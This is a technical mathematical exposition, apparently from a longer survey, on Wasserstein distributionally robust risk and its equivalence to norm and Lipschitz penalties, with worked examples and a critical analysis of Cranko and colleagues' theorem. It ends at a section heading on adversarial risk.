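The number $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of transport cost. For mass that starts at $z$, the inner supremum is the highest value the opponent can reach for the loss minus the penalty for the move. Staying at $z$ incurs no penalty, so this value is at least $f(z)$. The expectation averages it over the original data, and $\lambda r$ is the penalty for using the whole budget.

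One half of the theorem takes a single line. For any transport plan within the budget and any price $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(z')]=\mathbb{E}[f(z')-\lambda c(z,z')]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[c(z,z')]\le\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sup_{z'}\big(f(z')-\lambda c(z,z')\big)\Big]+\lambda r,$$

so every price gives an upper bound on the worst case. The harder half shows that the best price closes the gap. It requires that the loss have a finite average under $\mu$ and take the higher value wherever it jumps. The cost must be zero only for staying put, and must satisfy a mild continuity condition.

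In the earlier example, all the data sit at 0, the loss is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 onwards, and $r=0.1$. Moving a point to 0.5 incurs a penalty of $0.5\lambda$ and gives a loss of 1, so the inner supremum is $\max(1-0.5\lambda,0)$. The sum $0.1\lambda+\max(1-0.5\lambda,0)$ is smallest at $\lambda=2$, where it equals 0.2, matching the direct calculation.

When a worst-case plan exists, it depends on the optimal multiplier $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is positive, the plan uses the entire budget and moves mass from $z$ only to points $z'$ that maximise $f(z')-\lambda c(z,z')$. If $\lambda$ is zero, the budget is large enough to move all the mass to where the loss is highest. Blanchet and Murthy note that the worst-case loss is infinite if the loss grows faster than the transport cost, because moving a tiny amount of mass far enough then raises the average loss without limit. When the cost is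 distance, this happens for the squared error of any linear predictor with nonzero weights.

### The exact penalty for a linear predictor

Suppose now that the loss is $f(x,y)=L(w\cdot x-y)$ for regression or $f(x,y)=L(y\,(w\cdot x))$ for classification, where $L$ is a convex function of one variable with a finite Lipschitz constant. Inputs can be any vectors, the cost of moving an input is the distance $\|x-x'\|$, and changing a label costs infinity. Then

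$$\sup_{\nu:\,\mathrm{cost}(\mu,\nu)\le r}\mathbb{E}_\nu[f]=\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+r\,\mathrm{lip}(L)\,\|w\|_*.$$

In *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) proved this equivalence for logistic regression and the hinge loss. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proved it for convex Lipschitz losses in general.

The proof calculates the inner supremum of the duality theorem for each value of the dual variable $\lambda$. Moving an input a distance $d$ changes $w\cdot x$ by at most $\|w\|_*d$, and so raises the loss by at most $\mathrm{lip}(L)\|w\|_*d$. If $\lambda\ge\mathrm{lip}(L)\|w\|_*$, this increase is at most the penalty $\lambda d$, so the supremum is $f(x,y)$.

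If the penalty per unit of distance is lower, the supremum is infinite. The slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right, so $L$ approaches its steepest slope far out on the left or far out on the right. Because the predictor is linear, the opponent can move $w\cdot x$ as far as desired in either direction, changing it by $\|w\|_*$ per unit of distance. Far enough out, the loss keeps growing faster than the penalty, so the difference between them is unbounded.

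The minimum is therefore at $\lambda=\mathrm{lip}(L)\|w\|_*$, where the formula gives $r\,\mathrm{lip}(L)\|w\|_*+\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]$. When $\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]$ is the empirical risk, this is the usual training objective with a norm penalty. If we measure input changes in the maximum norm, $\|w\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, as in the Lasso, and if we use the Euclidean norm, it is the Euclidean length of $w$.

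| Loss | lip(L) | Where the slope is steepest |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | At every margin below 1 |
| Logistic, log(1 + e^(−margin)) | 1 | Only in the limit, as the margin falls without bound |
| Huber (quadratic for errors up to δ, linear beyond) | δ | At every error larger than δ |
| Quantile loss at level α | The larger of α and 1 − α | On one side of zero error, or both if α = 0.5 |

The entry in the last column determines whether an opponent needs to split the mass of a training example. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues consider an opponent who must move each training example as a whole, by an average distance of at most $r$. This opponent can achieve the same worst case as one who can split examples if, for every $w$, at least one training example lies where the loss is steepest. For the hinge loss, this steepness condition generalises the non-separability condition of Xu and colleagues.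 The steepness condition never holds for the logistic loss.

The exact form of the penalty depends on assumptions that may be unrealistic. An infinite cost for changing labels assumes that every label in the data is correct, which Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues consider untenable in most applications. With a finite cost, their classifier also guards against wrong labels. In tests with the Euclidean norm, it ranked new examples better than the ordinary regularised support vector machine on seven of ten data sets, but by at most 0.7 points on a 100-point scale.

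The squared Euclidean penalty used in ridge regression and weight decay does not fit the formula either. For each radius, some weight on the squared penalty gives the same solution, but that weight depends on the data, so one cannot determine the radius from the weight alone.

### The hinge loss on a point with a safe margin

Let $w=(3,4)$, and let the data be the single point $x=(0.4,0.2)$ with label +1. Its margin is $1.2+0.8=2$, so its hinge loss is 0. Suppose an adversary can move the input by a Euclidean distance of at most $r=0.1$. The dual norm of $w$ is 5, so the margin falls by at most 0.5, to 1.5, and the loss stays at 0. The adversarial risk is therefore 0.

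The adversary that can change the whole distribution can move a fraction $m$ of the mass a distance $0.1/m$ and leave the rest in place. This reduces the margin of the moved part to $2-0.5/m$. For $m\le0.5$, the loss on the moved part is $0.5/m-1$, so the expected loss is $m(0.5/m-1)=0.5-m$.

| Fraction moved | Distance | Margin after the move | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
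| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −3 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 10 | −48 | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 100 | −498 | 0.499 |

The expected loss approaches 0.5 as the fraction shrinks, and the penalty is also $0.1\times5=0.5$, though no single distribution attains this value. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues construct worst-case distributions the same way in general, by moving an ever smaller share of one training example further and further away.

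If the point had a margin of 0.5 instead, its loss would be 0.5, and moving it by 0.1 would reduce the margin to 0 and raise the loss to 1. The adversarial risk, the distributionally robust risk and the regularised risk would then all equal 1. The penalty overstates the danger from small changes only for points on the flat part of the loss, which the classifier already gets right by a comfortable margin.

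The equality also assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily far from the data. If no input can move further than 1, the worst case in the example is 0.4. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the exact formula does not apply to images. For bounded inputs, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues replace the norm penalty with a larger optimisation problem, which can still be solved efficiently for piecewise linear losses such as the hinge loss.

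### Choosing the radius

Since the penalty weight is the radius of the ball, we can choose it by asking how far the sample could be from the true distribution. One way is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability, but with $d$ inputs and $n$ examples, the required radius shrinks only at about the rate $n^{-1/d}$. With ten inputs, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as much data.

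Blanchet and colleagues found a less demanding criterion. They call weights plausible if they minimise the expected loss under at least one distribution in the ball, and they take the smallest radius at which the true weights are plausible with, say, 95 per cent confidence. This radius shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as much data. In their experiments with the square-root Lasso, the method performed about as well as cross-validation, which tries many penalty weights on held-out data. The resulting ball is usually too small to contain the true distribution, so the guarantee concerns the weights and does not cover every distribution that could have produced the sample.

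### Squared error and higher-order transport costs

The worst-case squared error is finite if the transport cost grows with the square of the distance. More generally, a ball of order $p$ contains the distributions that can be reached by moving mass so that the average $p$-th power of the distance moved is at most $r^p$. The ball used so far has order 1. At order ∞, no mass may move further than $r$.

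At order 2, Blanchet and colleagues showed that the worst-case squared error of a linear predictor is

$$\big(\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}+r\|w\|_*\big)^2,$$

where MSE is the mean squared error on the data. We can derive this from the duality theorem. For an example with residual $e$, moving the input a distance $t$ in the worst direction gives the squared error $(|e|+t\|w\|_*)^2$. After subtracting the price $\lambda t^2$, the largest value is $e^2\lambda/(\lambda-\|w\|_*^2)$, provided that $\lambda>\|w\|_*^2$. Averaging over the examples, adding $\lambda r^2$ and minimising over $\lambda$ gives the formula. With the maximum norm on inputs, it has the same minimiser as the square-root Lasso. The best distance $t$ is proportional to $|e|$, so this opponent makes the same changes as the adversary who corrupts the columns. In the earlier example, both move the first training example by 0.3 in each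 feature and the second by 0.4.

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, connect this case to adversarial training. For every order $p$ from 2 to ∞, they prove that the worst-case squared error equals

$$\sup_{t_1,\dots,t_n\ge0}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|e_i|+t_i\|w\|_*\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Big(\frac1n\sum_i t_i^p\Big)^{1/p}\le r,$$

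where $e_i$ is the residual of example $i$. Each example has its own allowance $t_i$, and the order determines how unevenly the opponent can distribute the allowances. At $p=\infty$ every allowance equals $r$, and the formula is the adversarial risk. At $p=2$ it reduces to the square-root Lasso formula. Below $p=2$ the worst case is infinite.

Expanding the squares at the two ends of the range shows how close the two risks are:

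$$p=2:\ \mathrm{MSE}+2r\|w\|_*\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}+r^2\|w\|_*^2,\qquad p=\infty:\ \mathrm{MSE}+2r\|w\|_*\,\mathrm{MAE}+r^2\|w\|_*^2,$$

where MAE is the mean absolute error. Only the middle term differs. If the residuals are 0 and 4, with $\|w\|_*=3$ and $r=1$, the adversarial risk is 29 and the order-2 risk is about 34. The opponent at order 2 leaves the perfectly fitted example alone and spends everything on the other one. If all residuals have the same size, the two risks coincide.

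Stefansson and colleagues prove that many statistical properties hold for the whole range. The prediction error on the training inputs shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/2}$, and as fast as $1/n$ under conditions on the data and on the number of relevant features. The radius that achieves these rates does not depend on the noise level, whereas the ordinary Lasso needs an estimate of that level. In simulations with $p = 2, 3, 6$ and $\infty$, the errors shrank at the predicted rates.

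Their results also show that a small radius may barely restrain an expressive linear model. If there are more features than examples and the rows of the table are linearly independent, many choices of $w$ fit the data perfectly. Below a certain positive radius, the robust solution is the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm. Eliminating the remaining errors reduces the middle term in proportion to $r$, while the extra weight needed adds a penalty in proportion to $r^2$, so fitting every label is best when $r$ is small. Above a second threshold, the best $w$ is zero.

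### Why additive penalties are rare above order 1

The squared-error formulas have a middle term that depends on both the errors and the weights, so they are not of the form "risk plus penalty". The worst-case hinge loss also stops having that form when the order rises above 1. In the example with margin 2 and $r=0.1$, the worst-case expected loss is 0.5 at order 1 and 0 at order ∞. At order 2, the best plan moves one sixteenth of the mass a distance of 0.4, for an expected loss of 0.0625. Moving a tiny fraction very far, which produced the exact penalty at order 1, raises the loss less than this plan does, because order 2 limits the mean squared distance.

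Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026) found an exception in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*. Quantile regression predicts a chosen quantile of the label instead of its mean. At level $\alpha=0.9$, the loss is 0.9 per unit when the label is above the prediction and 0.1 per unit when it is below, so the best prediction is the 90th percentile. Their opponent may also change the labels. For every order $p\ge1$, if the best intercept (the constant added to the predictor) is chosen in each case, the worst-case risk equals the ordinary risk plus $c_{\alpha,p}\,r\,\|(w,-1)\|_*$. The extra entry of −1 accounts for changes to the labels.

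The equality is easy to check at order ∞. Let $R=r\|(w,-1)\|_*$ be the largest change the opponent can make to a residual. At $\alpha=0.9$, the larger of the losses after shifting the residual by $+R$ or $-R$ equals the original quantile loss with the residual shifted by $+0.8R$, plus $0.18R$. Raising the intercept by $0.8R$ cancels this shift and leaves only the penalty $0.18R$. With a fixed intercept, the equality fails at all orders above 1 unless $\alpha=0.5$.

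| Order p | Penalty constant at α = 0.9 | Change in the intercept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.33R |
| ∞ | 0.18 | 0.8R |

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for any order above 1, the quantile loss is the only convex loss, up to shifting and rescaling, whose worst-case risk with the best intercept exceeds the ordinary risk by a constant times $r$ for every distribution and every radius. Adversarial training corresponds to order ∞, so even for linear models it is rarely equivalent to adding a fixed norm penalty.

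### Why the proofs need linearity

At order 1, the upper bound holds for any loss with a finite Lipschitz constant. The proof uses linearity to show that the opponent can reach this bound. From every input, the score $w\cdot x$ rises fastest in the same direction and at the same rate, however far the input moves. A convex loss therefore eventually reaches its steepest slope and stays there.

A nonlinear predictor can be steep in one place and flat everywhere else. The wave $0.01\sin(10{,}000x)$ has a Lipschitz constant of 100, but with the label 0 and the absolute error as the loss, the loss is bounded, so the inner supremum stays finite even when the dual multiplier is below 100. The worst case can therefore lie far below the Lipschitz bound. Cranko and colleagues' 2021 theorem deals with losses beyond the linear case.

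Kernel methods partly avoid the problem, because a kernel predictor is linear in the bumps $k(\cdot,x)$ that represent the inputs. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues apply the linear theorem in the RKHS, where the opponent moves the bumps instead of the inputs and the penalty becomes the RKHS norm. But most functions in an RKHS do not correspond to any input. For the Gaussian kernel, the distance between two bumps is $\sqrt{2-2k(x,x')}$, which never exceeds $\sqrt2$, but the opponent in the function space can still move mass a distance of 100, as in the hinge example. The RKHS penalty therefore gives an upper bound on the risk from changed inputs, and the bound may be loose.

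## The 2021 theorem linking distributional robustness to the Lipschitz constant

### The statement

The equalities for linear predictors rely on a slope that is the same everywhere. Theorem 1 of Cranko and colleagues makes assumptions only about the predictor's loss $f$, so it also applies to neural networks and kernel machines. The input space $X$ is a separable Banach space, such as ordinary $d$-dimensional space or an infinite-dimensional space of signals. The transport cost of moving a unit of mass from $x$ to $x'$ is $c(x-x')$, where $c$ is usually a norm. The generalised Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{lip}_c(f)$ is the smallest $\lambda$ for which $|f(x)-f(x')|\le\lambda\,c(x-x')$ for all $x$ and $x'$. If $c$ is a norm, this is the ordinary constant $\mathrm{lip}(f)$.

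Suppose that this constant is finite and that $f$ has a finite average under the data distribution $\mu$. Then for every radius $r\ge0$ there is a number $\Delta\ge0$, the slackness, with

$$\sup_{\nu:\,\mathrm{cost}(\mu,\nu)\le r}\mathbb{E}_\nu[f]+\Delta=\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+r\,\mathrm{lip}_c(f),$$

$$\Delta\le r\,\mathrm{lip}_c(f)-\max\big\{0,\;r\,\mathrm{lip}_c(\mathrm{co}f)-\mathbb{E}_\mu[f-\mathrm{co}f]\big\}.$$

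If $\Delta=0$, the regularised risk equals the distributionally robust risk. If $\Delta=r\,\mathrm{lip}_c(f)$, the opponent cannot raise the loss, so the regularised risk exceeds the robust risk by the full penalty.

The function $\mathrm{co}f$ is the convex envelope of $f$, the largest convex function that is nowhere greater than $f$. For example, the W-shaped loss $f(x)=\big||x|-1\big|$ falls from 1 at 0 to 0 at $\pm1$, then rises with slope 1 on both sides. Its envelope is $\max(|x|-1,0)$, which replaces the hump between $-1$ and $1$ with 0 and keeps the two arms, so the gap $f-\mathrm{co}f$ is 1 at 0 and 0 wherever $|x|\ge 1$. If $f$ is convex, it is its own envelope, so the upper bound on $\Delta$ is $r\,\mathrm{lip}_c(f)-r\,\mathrm{lip}_c(f)=0$ and the equality holds.

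### The proof in four steps

The proof starts from Blanchet and Murthy's duality theorem. By this theorem, when the cost is a norm, the robust risk is the minimum of $\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_\mu[f^\lambda]$ over all $\lambda\ge0$, where $f^\lambda(x)=\sup_{x'}\big(f(x')-\lambda\|x-x'\|\big)$.

The next step is a lemma that $f^\lambda=f$ everywhere if and only if $\lambda\ge\mathrm{lip}(f)$. If $\lambda\ge\mathrm{lip}(f)$, moving from $x$ to $x'$ raises the loss by at most $\lambda\|x-x'\|$, so not moving is optimal and $f^\lambda(x)=f(x)$. Conversely, $f^\lambda=f$ means that $f(x')-f(x)\le\lambda\|x-x'\|$ for every pair, so the Lipschitz constant of $f$ is at most $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda=\mathrm{lip}(f)$ in the duality formula gives $\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+r\,\mathrm{lip}(f)$. The minimum over $\lambda$ is at most this value, so $\Delta\ge0$.

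The size of the gap depends on the multipliers $\lambda$ below $\mathrm{lip}(f)$. If $f$ is convex, these multipliers don't help, because $f^\lambda$ is infinite at every point, as it was for linear predictors. For any such $\lambda$, there are points $a$ and $b$ between which $f$ rises by more than $\lambda$ per unit of distance, and convexity keeps it rising at least that fast beyond $b$. The mass may first have to reach the line through $a$ and $b$, but this adds only a fixed amount to the distance it moves. The minimum is therefore at $\lambda=\mathrm{lip}(f)$, and a convex loss has no slackness.

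For a general loss, the last step uses the envelope as a lower bound. Since $\mathrm{co}f\le f$, the worst case for $f$ is at least the worst case for $\mathrm{co}f$, which the previous step calculates exactly. The opponent can also leave the data alone. Hence

$$\sup_{\nu:\,\mathrm{cost}(\mu,\nu)\le r}\mathbb{E}_\nu[f]\ge\max\big\{\mathbb{E}_\mu[f],\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[\mathrm{co}f]+r\,\mathrm{lip}(\mathrm{co}f)\big\},$$

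and subtracting this from the regularised risk gives the bound on $\Delta$.

Cranko and colleagues prove the third step with tools for minimising a difference of two convex functions, carry out the fourth inside the expectation, and reach the same bound. Their published lemma for the third step omits the condition that $f$ is convex, which their February 2020 preprint includes. The lemma is false without it. For $f(x)=\min(|x|,1)$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the best move from 0 is to 1, so $f^\lambda(0)=0.5$, whereas the lemma would give either $f(0)=0$ or infinity. The theorem still holds because the proof applies the lemma only to the envelope, which is convex.

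### How much of this was new

Cranko and colleagues compare their assumptions with those of three earlier works: the paper by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues on linear predictors, the tutorial *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), and Gao and Kleywegt's *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016). The tutorial contains the inequality for any Lipschitz loss and the equality for convex losses.

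| Result | Relation | Loss | Data distribution | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues | Equality | Convex Lipschitz loss of a linear predictor | Training sample | d-dimensional |
| 2019 tutorial | Inequality | Any Lipschitz loss | Any | d-dimensional |
| 2019 tutorial | Equality | Convex and Lipschitz | Training sample | d-dimensional |
| Gao and Kleywegt | Inequality | Lipschitz, up to an added constant | Any | Complete separable metric space |
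| Theorem 1 | Inequality | Any Lipschitz loss | Any | Separable Banach space |
| Theorem 1 | Equality | Convex and Lipschitz | Any | Separable Banach space |

The paper lists both earlier inequalities as results about training samples only, which understates them. The tutorial restricts only its later theorems to training samples, and Gao and Kleywegt prove a lemma that covers every data distribution. The inequality was therefore already known in great generality. The equality for convex losses was known for training samples in $d$ dimensions, and Theorem 1 extends it to every data distribution and to infinite-dimensional inputs.

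The main novelty is the bound on the slackness, which Cranko and colleagues say they quantify tightly "for the first time". They note that the two theorems in the tutorial already imply a weaker bound,

$$\Delta\le r\big(\mathrm{lip}(f)-\mathrm{lip}(\mathrm{co}f)\big)+\rho(f),$$

where $\rho(f)$ is the largest gap between $f$ and its envelope anywhere. Theorem 1 improves on it in two ways. It replaces the largest gap by the average gap over the data, and it caps the result at the whole penalty $r\,\mathrm{lip}(f)$. To show the difference, they use a parabola-shaped bump of height 1 and width $r_0$ that is 0 elsewhere. Its steepest slope is $4/r_0$, so at $r=r_0$ the penalty is 4. The older bound allows a slackness of 5, and Theorem 1 allows 4.

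### What holds for every loss and what needs convexity

For a general Lipschitz loss, the theorem proves only that the regularised risk is at least as large as the robust risk, although the paper's title uses the word "equals". According to *Nash Equilibria, Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023), the exact worst case is generically hard to compute when the loss is not convex, even for data concentrated on finitely many points. The inequality avoids this computation whenever a bound on the Lipschitz constant is available. Kuhn and colleagues extend it from the average loss to other measures of risk. For the average over the worst 5 per cent of losses, for example, the penalty at order 1 becomes 20 times as heavy.

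The theorem guarantees equality only when $f$ is convex in the input, or close to it. Its bound on the slackness $\Delta$ is zero exactly when $f$ has the same Lipschitz constant as its convex envelope and touches it at almost every data point. The W-shaped loss meets this condition if all the data lie at distance 1 or more from 0. Cranko and colleagues write in their conference slides that the paper can "tightly characterize equality", but the condition is only sufficient. For example, if all the data lie at 0, the W-shaped loss still has zero slackness because its arms rise with slope 1 forever, but the theorem's bound on $\Delta$ is positive.

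To handle labels when the transport cost of changing one is infinite, Cranko and colleagues apply the theorem with a separate envelope for each label, and the penalty uses the largest Lipschitz constant over all labels. For convex losses, the opponent can attain this penalty by using the whole budget on examples whose label has that constant, even if they make up only 1 per cent of the data. If a label never occurs in the data, the opponent has no examples of it to move, so its constant should not count.

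Requiring the loss to be convex in the input severely restricts a classifier. Let $v$ be the score of a two-class classifier with logistic or hinge loss. For the label +1, the loss is below its value at $v = 0$ exactly where $v > 0$. The inputs where a convex function is below a given value form a convex set, so the region where $v > 0$ must be convex. The same argument for the label −1 shows that the remaining region must be convex too. Two convex regions that together fill the whole space can only meet along a flat boundary, so the loss can be convex for both labels only if the classifier divides the inputs as a linear classifier does. For example, the loss of a network that recognises a disc-shaped class cannot be convex for both labels, because the region outside a disc is not convex.

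A flat boundary does not make the loss convex either. For the label +1, a single ReLU neuron with score $v(x)=\max(x,0)$ has logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-\max(x,0)})$. This loss is constant at about 0.69 for negative $x$ and then decreases towards 0, which no convex function does.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for multiclass classification, is convex in the outputs of the network's last layer, and so also in the features that feed this layer. *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues, 2018) used this convexity in a precursor of the theorem. Let $\phi$ be the map from inputs to features. Shifting the input distribution by $r$ shifts the feature distribution by at most $r\,\mathrm{lip}(\phi)$, and the exact formula applies to the worst case in feature space. This gives a penalty of $r$ times $\mathrm{lip}(\phi)$ times the Lipschitz constant of the last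 layer's loss. It is only an upper bound on the worst case over inputs, because most shifts in feature space do not correspond to any change of input. The RKHS penalty is loose for the same reason.

### A test on the capped loss

The loss $f(x)=\min(|x|,1)$ has Lipschitz constant 1. Its convex envelope is 0, because a convex function bounded above by 1 is constant and $f(0)=0$. Theorem 1 then gives $\Delta\le r-\max\{0,\,0-\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]\}=r$ for every data distribution $\mu$.

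| Data | Radius | Ordinary risk | Robust risk | Regularised risk | Slackness | Theorem's bound on the slackness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All at 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All at 3 | any r | 1 | 1 | 1 + r | r | r |

The first two rows use the earlier example with this loss. The penalty is exact at the small radius, and half of it is excess at the large one. In the third row, the loss starts at its maximum, so all of the penalty is excess. The theorem's bound is correct in each case, but it always equals the whole penalty, so it can't be used to tell an exact penalty from a useless one.

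### Bounded losses

The capped loss is typical of a large class. Suppose $f$ never exceeds some number $M$ on the whole space, and let $g$ be a convex function with $g\le f$. If $g$ took a larger value at $b$ than at $a$, it would keep rising along the line from $a$ through $b$ and eventually pass $M$. So $g$ is constant, and the envelope of a bounded loss is the constant $\inf f$. Its Lipschitz constant is 0, and the bound becomes

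$$\Delta\le r\,\mathrm{lip}(f)-\max\big\{0,\,-\mathbb{E}_\mu[f-\inf f]\big\}=r\,\mathrm{lip}(f).$$

By the theorem, the robust risk then lies between $\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]$ and $\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+r\,\mathrm{lip}(f)$. The lower bound is trivial because the adversary can leave $\mu$ unchanged, and the upper bound is the known inequality.

This affects the universal approximators that the paper uses. In the RKHS of the Gaussian kernel, the reproducing property gives $|v(x)|\le\|v\|$ for every input, so every predictor in the space is bounded. For a fixed label, any continuous loss of a bounded predictor is also bounded. The slackness bound is therefore the whole penalty for every Gaussian kernel machine, data distribution and radius. Networks whose outputs stay within a fixed range have the same problem. The penalty may still be close to exact in these cases, as in the first row of the table, but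 showing this requires another argument. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) also notes that the exact regularised form does not generally hold for such flexible predictors.

### In what sense the bound is tight

Cranko and colleagues support their claim of tightness with Proposition 1, which uses the largest gap $\rho(f)$. Let $f$ attain its maximum on a set $X_0$, and consider all data distributions on $X_0$. The proposition states that the largest slackness among them is exactly

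$$r\,\mathrm{lip}(f)-\max\{0,\;r\,\mathrm{lip}(\mathrm{co}f)-\rho(f)\}.$$

The proof puts all the data at a point $x_0$ where $f$ is largest. Moving the data cannot raise the loss, so the robust risk is $f(x_0)$ and the slackness is the whole penalty, $r\,\mathrm{lip}(f)$. Theorem 1 never allows more than that, so this is the largest slackness and the maximum in the formula must be 0. This is the case in the third row of the table. A loss with a maximum over the whole space is bounded, so its envelope is constant, and the terms with $\mathrm{co}f$ and $\rho(f)$ have no effect. Gao and Kleywegt had already given such an example, with the loss $\max(1-x^2,0)$ and all the data at 0, where the data distribution is its own worst case.

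The bound is thus tight in the sense that some data distribution attains it. For a predictor, that distribution consists of inputs on which its loss is already maximal, a situation that training does not produce.

Cranko and colleagues also read the proposition as showing that the bound is tight for upper semicontinuous losses (a class that includes all continuous ones) and data on any compact set, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The proof does not support this, because the opponent may move mass out of $X_0$ to places where the loss is higher. The W-shaped loss with data on the interval from −1 to 1 is a counterexample. Its maximum on this interval is 1, at 0. Its Lipschitz constant, that of its envelope and its largest gap are all 1, so the formula gives a largest slackness of $\min(r,1)$. The true slackness is 0 for every data distribution, since the opponent can always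 send a tiny share of the mass far out along an arm.

When inputs have a fixed range, as pixel values do, the equality fails even for linear predictors, and the penalty can be positive when the loss cannot rise. This happens for $f(x)=x$ on the interval from 0 to 1 with all the data at 1.

### Losses that grow at least linearly

The bound improves on the whole penalty only if $r\,\mathrm{lip}(\mathrm{co}f)$ exceeds the average gap $\mathbb{E}_\mu[f-\mathrm{co}f]$, so the envelope cannot be constant. If the loss is never negative, $f$ must therefore lie above some function $\max(w\cdot x+b,0)$ with $w\neq0$, so it must grow at least linearly in every direction on one side of a hyperplane. Growth in most directions may not be enough. The loss $\min(|x_1|,|x_2|)$ grows along every line through the origin except the two axes, but its envelope is 0 because the loss is 0 on the axes and every point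 is an average of points on them.

Regression with the absolute error meets the condition if the predictor is a linear function plus a bounded correction. For large inputs the loss grows like that of the linear part, however steep the correction is. Consider the loss

$$f(x)=|x|+0.01+0.01\sin(10{,}000x).$$

The ripple gives $f$ a Lipschitz constant of 101. Since $|x|\le f(x)\le|x|+0.02$, its envelope has Lipschitz constant 1 and lies at most 0.02 below $f$. At $r=0.5$ the penalty is 50.5, and the theorem bounds the slackness by $50.5-(0.5-0.02)=50.02$. The true slackness is at least 49.98, because no opponent can raise the average loss by more than 0.52. The theorem's bound is therefore within 0.04 of the true slackness, and the penalty is about 100 times too large.

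The condition also involves the radius. For the W-shaped loss with all the data at 0, the average gap is 1, so the bound is $\min(r,1)$. At $r=10$, this guarantees that at least nine tenths of the penalty reflects a real worst case, but at $r=0.1$ the bound equals the whole penalty and guarantees nothing. Adversarial examples usually involve small radii, where the bound helps only if the loss nearly touches its envelope at the data points.

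### Costs of degree above 1

The preprint requires a sublinear cost, that is, a convex cost that doubles when the distance doubles. The published theorem allows any convex cost of degree $k\ge1$, which is multiplied by $2^k$ when the distance doubles. This extension adds nothing useful, even for the squared distance ($k=2$) and so the balls of order 2 that suit the squared error, because for $k>1$ only constant functions have a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the cost.

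To show this, suppose that $|f(x)-f(x')|\le\lambda\,c(x-x')$ for all pairs, and split the straight path from $x$ to $x'$ into $n$ equal steps. Each step costs $c(x-x')/n^k$, so $f$ changes by at most $\lambda\,c(x-x')/n^k$ on each, and over the whole path

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le n\cdot\frac{\lambda\,c(x-x')}{n^k}=\frac{\lambda\,c(x-x')}{n^{k-1}}.$$

This holds for every $n$, and for $k>1$ the right-hand side tends to 0, so $f(x)=f(x')$. With the squared distance and two points at distance 1, ten steps limit the change in $f$ to $0.1\lambda$ and a thousand steps to $0.001\lambda$. $f$ can vary only in directions where the cost is infinite, such as a change of label, and there it may vary freely.

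For $f(x)=x$, the ratio of the change in $f$ to the squared distance is $1/|x-x'|$. The problem occurs at small distances, because this ratio grows without bound as the points approach each other. At large distances, it falls to 0. *A Robust Learning Algorithm for Regression Models Using Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017) gives this vanishing growth as a reason to use order 1 only.

At degree 1, the theorem does cover costs that are not norms, but the published definition of $\mathrm{lip}_c(f)$ can give the wrong constant when the cost is asymmetric. Suppose that raising an input by one unit costs 1 and lowering it by one unit costs 2. The hinge loss $\max(1-x,0)$ rises only when the input falls, so a budget of $r$ raises it by at most $r/2$. The published definition takes the absolute value of the change in $f$, so it also counts the fall in the loss when the input rises. This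 gives a constant of 1 and a penalty twice as large as it should be, so the theorem's equality fails. The preprint's definition uses $f(x)-f(x')$ without the absolute value, which avoids the error.

One way to get a meaningful bound for higher degrees is to add a constant to the condition, as Gao and Kleywegt do. If $|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|^p+M$ for all pairs, then no distribution in the ball of order $p$ and radius $r$ changes the average loss by more than $Lr^p+M$. For $f(x)=x$ and $p=2$, the condition holds with $M=1/(4L)$ for any positive $L$. Choosing $L=1/(2r)$ gives a bound of $r$, and shifting all the data by $r$ attains it.

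The other way is to put the Lipschitz condition on a root of the loss. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, write the loss as $f=\psi^p$ with $\psi\ge0$. If $\psi$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, the worst case over the ball of order $p$ is at most

$$\Big(\big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]\big)^{1/p}+L\,r\Big)^p.$$

For $p=2$ and the squared error, $\psi$ is the absolute error, whose Lipschitz constant is at most that of the predictor. The square-root formula for linear regression therefore still gives an upper bound for any Lipschitz predictor, including a neural network. The bound is an equality only under further conditions on $\psi$.

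## From shifted distributions to perturbed inputs

Theorem 1 of Cranko and colleagues concerns an adversary who shifts the whole data distribution, whereas an adversarial example changes a single input. The Lipschitz-regularised risk is an upper bound on the risk in both cases, but the bound is looser for adversarial examples because the distributional adversary can also divide one total budget unevenly among inputs and split a data point's mass between several locations.

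### Adversarial risk as a ball of order ∞

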